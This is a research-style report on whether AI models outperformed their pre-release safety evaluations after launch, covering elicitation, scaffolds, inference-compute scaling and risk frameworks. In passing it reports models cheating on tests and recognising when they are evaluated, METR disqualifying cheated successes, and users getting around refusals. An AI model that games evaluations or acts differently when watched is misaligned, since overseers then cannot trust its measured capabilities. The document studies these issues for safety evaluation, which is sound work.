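# Did AI systems outperform their pre-release safety tests after launch? Scaffolds and high-compute tiers, 2024–2025

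## What is tested before release, and what can change afterwards

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. These tests of what a model can do are called pre-deployment evaluations. Testers may check whether the model can break into a computer system or help someone plan a biological weapon. The developer then publishes a system card, its report on the model's safety tests and risk ratings. These models are general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Testers can therefore try only a sample of what users will do.

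A pre-deployment evaluation covers one setup at one time. People then use the model for months, often with software and budgets that the testers did not have. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the more computing it uses on an answer. Some safety researchers feared that pre-release tests would understate what such a model could do once users gave it more computing time and better tools and surrounding software.

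The gap is the system's performance in use minus the performance reported before release, on the same task. For example, if a developer reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, and users later get it to solve 55% of the same set, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap can also be zero or negative.

### How test results became a risk rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out rules for rating a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research.

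The levels were defined in words, so someone had to judge which one a set of scores matched. In cybersecurity, a medium model made attackers markedly more productive at key tasks, for instance by more than halving the time they took. A high model could find and develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets with no human help. For biological and chemical threats, a medium model helped existing experts make a known threat, while a high model let anyone with basic training in the field do so.

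OpenAI rated each model's risk before and after mitigations, which are safety measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. It could deploy only models rated medium or below after mitigation, and could develop further only those rated high or below. A test that understated a model's risk could therefore lead OpenAI to release a model that should have been rated high.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testing the model throughout training and again just before launch. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended rating the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three risk categories. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium because of persuasion alone.

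How useful such ratings are depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing the "worst known case", which meant testing models without mitigations, using prompts tailored to the task and versions fine-tuned (given a little extra training) for a particular misuse. It also planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

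OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) went further. It now called for testing with the highest-capability system settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of actions. Even so, OpenAI would regard any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", meaning that the model can do at least what the test shows and may be able to do more. OpenAI therefore accepted in principle that deployed models might outperform their tests, and the dispute is about how far they did.

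The same revision dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work, and removed persuasion from the framework. The top level, critical, is still in use. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

Similarly, under Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers should consider what software others may build around a model and how much computing power may be available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee. In practice, safety reporting is less consistent than technical reporting. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, which are much like system cards, and found that more than 90% covered technical categories, but often fewer than half covered safety-critical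 ones. Where a developer reported no pre-release result, nobody can calculate how far later performance differed from it.

### Reasoning models and inference compute

Inference compute is the computing used to run a model, as opposed to training it. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes some computing to produce. A reasoning model such as o1 writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developer trains it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

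*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking per question. The charts showed computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

Besides thinking longer, a model can use more inference compute by making many attempts at a problem and choosing among them. OpenAI reported that o1, with one attempt per problem, averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A company can sell extra inference compute as a compute tier, a paid setting that uses more of it on each answer, as OpenAI did with o1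 pro mode.

### Four causes of a gap

A released system can score higher than its system card for four different reasons:

- The developer tested one checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, and released another.
- The system in use spends more inference compute than the testers allowed.
- Someone gives the model new tools or a new scaffold.
- The developer trains the model further, which makes it a new model.

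Changes after release can affect a model's performance a great deal. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it held back the full model and released o1-preview, which it described as an early version. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 44.6% on the AIME with single attempts, while o1 scored 74.4%. The difference was only four points on a test of graduate-level science questions.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the broadest early survey of tools and scaffolds. It estimated how much more training compute a developer would need to match the benefit of each improvement. Most of the techniques studied would take more than five times as much training compute to match, and some more than twenty times. These estimates were rough, drawn from other researchers' published results and specific to particular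 benchmarks. But the techniques were cheap, and Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people outside the big companies could use them. They suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one thought dangerous, to leave room for later improvements.

Only extra inference compute and new tools or scaffolds test the late-2024 fear directly, because these are what users can change after a model has been tested. A mismatch between the tested and released checkpoints is a fault in the testing, which the developer can fix by testing the final version. Further training produces a new model that needs its own tests. If its scores counted against the old system card, every card would seem to understate the model's capabilities once the company released a successor.

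The boundary around further training is unclear, though. Davidson and colleagues counted fine-tuning among their improvements, typically at less than 1% of the original training cost. Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, and OpenAI listed opening a model to fine-tuning as a deployment change that could require new tests.

Real systems can also combine further training with repeated attempts. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and had it generate many candidate programs per problem. OpenAI reported a score of 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. Comparing these two scores comes close to isolating the effect of more attempts, since the model and the problems stayed the same. Comparing 362 with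 a result for the ordinary o1 would also include the effect of the further training.

### Why repeated attempts raise scores

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The same model reaches this higher rate because it gets ten attempts and someone picks out one that worked.

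*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts can raise a model's score. An open model given real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time, built on stronger models, fixed 43%.

The 89% depends on two conditions, and both often fail. Even if attempts at the same task are independent, tasks differ in difficulty, which an average success rate hides. Suppose the 20% model succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest. Its pass@10 is then about 50%, because extra attempts don't help on the tasks it cannot do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organisation METR, reports a real case. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always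 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured the resulting error. A small open model succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them with ten tries at each. Its measured success rates on the individual problems implied that it would solve 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

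The other condition is that someone can recognise the right answer. A user who can't tell which of the ten attempts are right and picks one at random is back at 20%. Software usually comes with tests that run automatically, but wrong programs can pass them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that there is then no easy way to guarantee that a chosen answer is correct.

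Even with a fairly good checker, the success rate is much lower than with a perfect one. For example, the 20% model might face equally hard tasks with a checker that accepts all right answers and one wrong answer in ten. If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, a formula that Iyengar derives gives a success rate of about 69% after ten attempts, and more attempts would not raise it above 71%.

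Voting does even worse when the model's most common answer is wrong. Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best score from voting or a trained scoring program rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer (pass@k) from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38%.

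Pass@k is therefore a better measure of danger for some tasks than for others. An attacker trying to break into a server usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, though failed attempts may alert the defenders. Someone following instructions for growing a pathogen does not find out as quickly, and ten conflicting sets of instructions may be little better than one.

### Time horizon and uplift

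Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR also reports a time horizon: the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and ran AI models on the same set. They then fitted a curve for each model:

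probability of success = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. Success is therefore 50% when t equals the time horizon, h. For OpenAI's model o3, h was about 110 minutes. This is how long the tasks take a person, and the model itself may work much faster. Succeeding 50% of the time is also fairly unreliable performance. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter.

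Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring it takes human volunteers and a comparison group. In 2023, OpenAI outlined a test in which biologists would write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine plus GPT. A model can score higher when tested on its own without giving users any uplift, for instance if they cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

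### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons of results from before and after release must use the same task. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports cybersecurity tests that the American and British AI safety institutes each ran before o1's release. On the American set of 40 challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best other model solved 35%. On the easier "apprentice" level of the British set, o1 solved 36% and the best other model solved 46%. If one institute's figure were used as the baseline and the other's as the later result, the gap between them would come entirely from the choice of challenges.

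Comparisons must also use the same scoring method. The news article *Higher Reasoning* reports that o1 pro mode beat o1 on AIME problems by 8 points on single tries and by 13 when a problem counted as solved only if all four tries were correct. The difference can even change sign with the number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k.

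Finally, a comparison requires knowing the budget and the scaffold used both before and after release. The budget includes the number of attempts and the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write per attempt. METR chooses a scaffold using a small practice set, runs each task six times under token and time limits, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The two institutes had to rework their scaffolds because the version of o1 they received made errors when calling tools, and NIST noted that a version better optimised for tool use might have scored higher. The American institute also found that access to bioinformatics software improved o1's results on biology questions.

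New tools can also distort a comparison. A model that can search the web may find the published answers to a test. This is one form of contamination, in which a score rises because the model found or remembered the answers. The system in use then scores higher than the result in its system card, even though its ability hasn't improved.

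## The case that tests understated what was released

When OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, it rated the model's risk as medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Later that month Zvi Mowshowitz argued in a newsletter post, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that the tests behind these ratings could not support them. Lawrence Chan, who then worked at METR, which had tested o1 before its release, replied to him online. Their exchange contains most of the argument that pre-deployment evaluations understate what a company is about to release.

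### From a lower bound to a release decision

A model that breaks into a server during a test is able to break into that server, but a model that fails does not necessarily lack the ability. The testers may have given it a poor prompt, too few tokens or a faulty tool. Chan wrote that elicitation provides "existence proofs" and rarely, if ever, "completeness proofs". One prompt that works is strong evidence of an ability, but to show that the ability is missing, testers would have to search through all the reasonable prompts, and there are far too many.

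In a passage of the o1 system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI called its test results a lower bound on potential risks. It said that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds could bring out behaviour the tests had missed.

Mowshowitz replied that a company deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound on what the model can do. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, and under OpenAI's rules at the time, a test that showed a high-risk ability was enough to hold the model back until safety measures had reduced the risk. But a poor result clears a model only if nobody else can get a much better result from it.

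In practice, an upper bound can be an estimate. METR (2024) published guidelines for evaluators to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggested checking these declarations later, by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the forecast with the model's later performance. It described the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

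According to Chan, a claim that a model can't do something generally rests on the unstated assumption that the testers tried as hard as anyone feasibly could after release. He thought this was almost certainly false, because far more people use a model than test it. Users also have months to work with a model, while METR had only about ten days to evaluate o1-preview.

Users can also copy each other, so only one group needs to find a much better way to run the model. If each of 500 groups has a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, by the same arithmetic as for pass@k. This assumes that a much better way exists, which depends on the model.

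Chan proposed giving testers some advantage that users lack. A developer can let them test a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or let them fine-tune the model a little. In its early biological tests, OpenAI had given experts models that did not refuse. Chan said that testers rarely get a substantial advantage, for practical and economic reasons.

### What METR found in o1-preview and o1

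METR's own tests gave some reason to think that better ways of running these models existed. METR ran o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on tasks in autonomy and AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. Work on the scaffold, which Chan put at a few days of human effort, had raised the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

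Much the same happened with o1, at a higher level. With a scaffold tailored to the model, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours for each task. Mowshowitz put this at double the result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. METR again declined to treat the result as a good upper bound, and its reasons appear in the passage of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes:

- Its first efforts to tailor the scaffold had raised performance significantly.
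- After that work, it judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.
- It did not know what format OpenAI had trained the model to use for calling tools.
- The model solved a reasoning task on which METR had never seen a public model succeed.

The two-hour figure comes from METR's comparison of o1's overall performance with that of people working under a time limit. It is not a time horizon, a measure METR introduced later, so comparing it with o3's time horizon of about 110 minutes would wrongly suggest that the later model was weaker.

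METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is weak evidence about a model's underlying ability and a small, general fix could remove it. Examples are a bug that cuts off the task's instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also recognises "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens.

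Mowshowitz took the 70% figure to mean that fixing even some of these failures would produce a big leap. Chan agreed that it was hard to set an upper limit on o1's abilities, but thought this reading was too strong. He wrote that METR's criterion for spurious failures was broad and covered many problems that small scaffold changes would probably not solve. In experiments with earlier models, about half of the failures METR classed as spurious could be fixed with little effort.

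An example shows what these proportions could mean for a score. Suppose that a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts and fails in 60%. If 70% of the failures are spurious, they make up 42% of all attempts. If half of those are easy to fix, the fixes could add up to 21 percentage points and bring the score to 61%. In general:

gain = (1 − s) · f · e · r

Here s is the success rate, f is the share of failures that are spurious, e is the share of spurious failures that are easy to fix, and r is the share of repaired attempts that succeed. The 21-point figure assumes that every repaired attempt succeeds (r = 1).

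An earlier experiment suggests a lower value. METR examined 152 failed attempts by GPT-4o and classed 51% of them as spurious. It then chose ten failures in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning did not support. METR rewound each attempt to that point, generated new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the model continue. Four of the ten attempts then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model got stuck repeating itself.

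If r is 0.4, the gain in the example falls from 21 points to about 8. But ten attempts is a very small sample, and METR had picked a kind of mistake that was easy to correct, so the lower figure is no more reliable than the higher one. Both figures also exclude any improvement that takes more than a little effort.

The possible gain is largest when the score is low. With the same proportions and r at 1, a model that scores 20% could gain 28 points, while one that scores 80% could gain only 7. Developers cite low scores as evidence of safety, so this kind of error matters most for the results they rely on.

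METR's reported result already includes the improvement it achieved in its few days, so that improvement doesn't count towards the gap. It is indirect evidence of what a few more days or a better-informed team might have added.

### The worry that OpenAI had misclassified o1

Mowshowitz suspected similar failures had affected OpenAI's own tests of cybersecurity and autonomy. METR had found o1 clearly stronger than earlier models on long tasks, whereas OpenAI's autonomy tests showed almost no improvement over o1-preview. Part of the explanation was that OpenAI, like METR, had tested an earlier checkpoint than the one released. But Mowshowitz thought poor elicitation had probably lowered the scores too.

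He wrote that he would not be surprised if o1 deserved a medium rating in more categories, but he would be surprised if it deserved a high rating in any.

That distinction matters because o1 was already rated medium overall, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy models with that rating. Raising cybersecurity or autonomy from low to medium would not have stopped the release, though it might have led to more safeguards. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical and biological threats, and for those risks it added new refusal policies and increased its monitoring of misuse.

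The more serious worry was about later models. Mowshowitz argued that the same combination of mistakes could lead a company to rate a model medium risk when modest adjustments would make it high risk. The company would then release the model without knowing it had misrated it, and might be unable to undo the mistake. Chan broadly agreed that tests could systematically underestimate new models' abilities as agents.

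OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same premise. It wrote that because its tests gave only a lower bound, it was important to release models in stages and watch how people used them. This approach is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw access. It is much weaker when anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also does little good if the first serious misuse comes before the company notices the new ability.

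### Two forecasts

Chan wrote that METR had not seen groundbreaking advances from better scaffolds. But agent scaffolds such as AIDE had substantially improved o1-preview's coding since its release, and he personally expected "comparable increases for o1 and o1-pro in the coming months".

Mowshowitz wrote that he would not be surprised if o1, especially if o1 pro was included, soon proved able to do "a lot better than 2 hours" on METR's chart, "plausibly even 4+ hours".

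Chan's forecast is firmer because he said what he expected, but he did not say how large the increase would be. Mowshowitz gave a figure, four hours, but said only that it would not surprise him, which is a weaker claim than expecting it. His figure refers to METR's comparison with people working under a time limit, so a four-hour time horizon would be a different result. Both forecasts are about o1 itself, with better software or the extra computing of o1 pro. The scaffolds that outside developers built around o1 can test them, but a strong result from a successor such as o3 would not confirm them.

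### The earlier idea of a compute-equivalent gain

A year before this exchange, Davidson and colleagues published a survey of tools and scaffolds that was based on a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C uses a new technique, and matching its performance without the technique would take an estimated C′ of training compute, the gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It then outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on these tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Many of their estimates are minimums like this one, because they come from cases in which a small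 model with a technique beat a larger one without it.

Some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied are close to what people later feared with o1. An agent scaffold called LATS improved results on a programming benchmark by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, at about 80 times the running cost. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submitting the one that a trained scoring program rated highest was worth a more than 26-fold increase, at about 200 times the running cost. Generating a thousand times as many candidate programs with DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode was worth a more than hundredfold increase. The researchers found too little data to estimate the gains from two other scaffolds.

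Compute-equivalent gains are easy to overinterpret. A technique can have a large gain on a benchmark simply because extra training does little to raise scores there. The gains can also be very narrow. Training GPT-3 on human feedback produced a gain of more than 3,900 in following instructions, as judged by human raters, but none on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting in mathematics, and acknowledged that some of their estimates looked implausibly high.

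These figures are also hard to use to predict the gap because Davidson and colleagues compared a model that had a technique with one that did not. Testers in 2024 already gave models tools, scaffolds and room to reason step by step, so the scores in system cards already included much of the benefit. Only improvements on the testers' own setup can add to the gap.

Still, the survey gives some reason to expect such improvements, because newer techniques often beat older ones of the same kind. For example, training a scoring program to check each step of a solution instead of only the final answer improved results over the earlier version about as much as using eight times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues concluded that deployed models would keep getting better as people found and refined such techniques.

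### Later versions of the argument

Chan and Mowshowitz were mainly concerned with scaffolds and fixable failures, which take some skill to improve. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord, described gains that require only money, because they come from using more inference compute. Many laws single out models by their training compute, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Ord pointed out that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute. A model could therefore fall below a legal threshold and still match models above it.

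Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can be worth three to ten times more training compute. His example uses 10,000 times more inference compute, which is four tenfold steps and would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times more training compute. That range includes the factor of 1,000 his example needs. In the same estimate, however, the benefit often levels off after a few tenfold steps, so the example is near the edge of what the evidence supports. Ord acknowledged these plateaus and said that getting past them takes substantial research and engineering. He added that companies were already finding ways to do so, and that o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini.

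Ord also explained why high costs might not protect against misuse. A company that serves millions of people can't afford to spend 10,000 times more on every answer, but someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers and can spend heavily on each. He therefore wanted regulators to assume significant inference budgets when they assess a model's risk.

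Ord's weapons example is less clear-cut than it looks. He wrote that extra inference compute helps most when a solution is objectively verifiable, as in some mathematics and programming, and instructions for making a pathogen are not easy to verify.

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes an "evaluation staleness gap" in safety tests. The gap arises when a developer tests a model at a fixed inference budget and people then run it with a larger one. Depending on the task, a score at one budget may be close to the best a model can do or may leave out substantial gains, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

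Caparelli Piochi expected the problem to be worse for agents, since one task may involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with its own long chain of reasoning. He described a hypothetical cybersecurity agent whose underlying model scores below the danger thresholds when tested alone. Once the agent can run code and search the web, it lists a target's weak points, looks up recently disclosed vulnerabilities and tries one attack after another. This thought experiment shows how a test could miss a danger but doesn't measure how often that happens.

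Caparelli Piochi proposed that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available for each call and run their dangerous-capability tests at the maximum budget they deploy. That would address companies that test a model at a low budget and sell it at a higher one. It would help less with agents, because a limit on each call does not limit total reasoning when a user can make hundreds of calls. He also noted that a declared budget works only where the provider controls the computers that run the model.

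Testing at larger budgets takes time and access, and by 2026 some testers said they were getting less of both. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published that July, some reported having days to study a new model instead of the weeks they used to have. Researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits, which ruled out large or thorough evaluations. These accounts make it more plausible that tests miss abilities, but they do not show how much higher the scores would have been with better access.

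Difficult tests had also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Chan, who had left METR by then, said the testing periods were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. He also said that models had begun to cheat more in tests and to recognise when someone was evaluating them, a problem that more time would not solve. Testers then have to work out how a model would behave if it did not know it was being tested.

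Some evaluators had come to think that testing just before release was too late anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Chan had noted in his reply to Mowshowitz that a company's staff probably start using a model before its safety evaluations begin.

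## The replies: the gap was small, or cannot be measured

Mowshowitz and Chan both thought users might get noticeably more out of a model than its testers had. Some people replied that a developer's own training already draws out most of what a model can do, leaving users little to add. Others replied that published test reports omit so much that nobody can work out how large the gap was.

### How much OpenAI's training had already brought out

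In March 2024 METR published an experiment on how much modest extra work would improve GPT-4 as an agent. It compared the model before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions with the first released version and the June 2023 update. All three ran in METR's simplest scaffold, which let them run commands and Python code.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It first switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them.

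The agents attempted 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering science questions with a browser. The raw model scored 5% and the June version 30%, a gain METR puts at 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded figures. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size. METR's own three steps added 8 more points, which was not statistically significant.

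METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has competently trained the model for agent work. Versions of AutoGPT and LangChain, two popular open-source agent projects, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

The 8-point figure is very uncertain because each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". It had tried only some of the known techniques, could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and had not focused on dangerous tasks, which OpenAI's training may have covered less well. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26-point figure may be too high. Some of those 26 points may also have come from the June update,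 which was further training after release.

The result also does not carry over easily to o1. Improving the scaffold had helped o1-preview substantially in METR's tests, and the version of o1 that the two government institutes tested had trouble calling tools. Perhaps OpenAI had trained GPT-4 well for the tools METR used but had not yet done the same for early reasoning models. If so, the gap should shrink as developers train models to use tools before testing them.

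### Whether reinforcement learning left less to find

By 2025 the argument had moved on to newer models. In an online debate that year, a writer who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture argued that developers were building up an "overhang" of abilities that models already have but nobody has yet discovered how to use. The writer said companies start on the next model before they have learned what the last one can do, so a model may already be past a danger threshold when a test first detects the ability.

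One commenter disagreed, and guessed that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it automatically does some of what a tester does by rewriting prompts. It should therefore draw out a model's abilities fairly well on the kinds of tasks, and at the inference budget, used in training. Spending vastly more on inference might give results that ordinary use would reach 6 to 12 months later, but the cost would make this somewhat impractical.

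The commenter made an exception for messy real-world work whose results are hard to check, because training cannot reliably reward success that is hard to detect. As a rough upper limit for such work, the commenter suggested assuming that better elicitation could raise the model's performance to its current level on checkable tasks. For example, if a model completes 60% of a set of programming tasks and 20% of comparable office tasks, a cautious tester would assume that it could reach 60% on the office tasks too.

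Another participant cited SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, to support the view that scaffolds add little. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller setup. But SWE-bench resembles the work that developers train their models on. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, the company attributed many of the model's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as better prompts and business tools.

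The history of reasoning models is a problem for this argument. Reinforcement learning improved models a great deal after 2023, when someone could have said that training had already drawn out most of GPT-4's abilities. A participant who otherwise doubted that scaffolds mattered much conceded this point. But it bears on the gap only indirectly, because a model that its developer trains further counts as a new model. The objection is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download and train.

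The exception for hard-to-check work also covers some of the most serious risks, including biological ones. The commenter thought it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. The argument that the gap was small is therefore stronger for programming and hacking than for biology.

Another participant suggested testing the whole claim by asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people used them as well as possible.

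### Scores far below the danger level

A test can badly understate a model's ability and still lead to the right risk rating. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes an extreme case. Meta tested a model's hacking skills with very poor elicitation, and when other researchers redid the tests, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's rating was right, although its test results did not justify it.

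Let m be the measured score, g the most that better elicitation could plausibly add, and T the score at which the model would become dangerous. The rating is safe if

m + g < T

The evaluator therefore only needs to know that the gap is smaller than T − m. AI Lab Watch's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* points out that an easier test may be enough when a model is far from a dangerous ability, because the model would pass the easier test before it became dangerous.

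METR used a wide margin of this kind in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR judged that even 20 hours, more than seven times as long, would be too short for a model to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control. It then checked several ways in which the measurement might be too low:

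- Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- Counting successes that the model had achieved by cheating raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.
- METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, but the benefit beyond 5 million was modest.
- OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's.

None of these results came close to 20 hours. METR needed such a large margin because it was also trying to cover models that OpenAI might build over the next six months. Its pessimistic projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 by March 2026, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first measured the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then disqualified successes that came from cheating, which lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Both figures are within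 the projection, but the comparison is rough because METR had expanded its set of tasks in the meantime.

The argument relied partly on OpenAI's statement to METR that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.

Chan had argued that testers would need to try as hard as anyone could after release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests a less demanding standard, under which testers need only be more capable than the people who might cause harm. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and skill than all the likely lone terrorists combined. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the team can use it too. But the developer must repeat the tests as methods improve and keep the model on its own servers. Redwood Research accepts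 that no test team can match the whole machine-learning research community, which could spend years improving a downloadable model.

In biology, the margin had become thin by 2025. AI Lab Watch quotes OpenAI as saying at o3's release that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as high-risk in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. A developer that does this no longer needs to show that the gap is small, because the stronger safeguards apply anyway.

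A margin is also hard to judge if the developer does not explain how it chose it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 25% on how well it explained its allowance for improvements made after training. The paper asked for more detail on the enhancements the company had considered, and noted that reasoning models leave more room for them. Davidson and colleagues had earlier recommended tracking how quickly such enhancements improve, so that developers could use the rate to set their margins.

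### Reports without a usable baseline

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed what the main developers had published about their safety tests and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safety measures. OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safety measures in place. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude for tests on weapons of mass destruction but did not say how often that version still refused. Meta published only one sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for such weapons, saying that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users.

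The omission matters because a model that refuses to answer gets a lower score even if it is able to answer. Suppose a model with safety training scores 20% on a set of dangerous questions, and would score 60% if it never refused. After release, a user finds a way around the refusals and gets 55%. If the developer published only the 20% score, the gap appears to be 35 points, but measured against the 60% it is minus 5. The user has shown that the safeguards are weak, but has not found any ability that a test without refusals would have missed.

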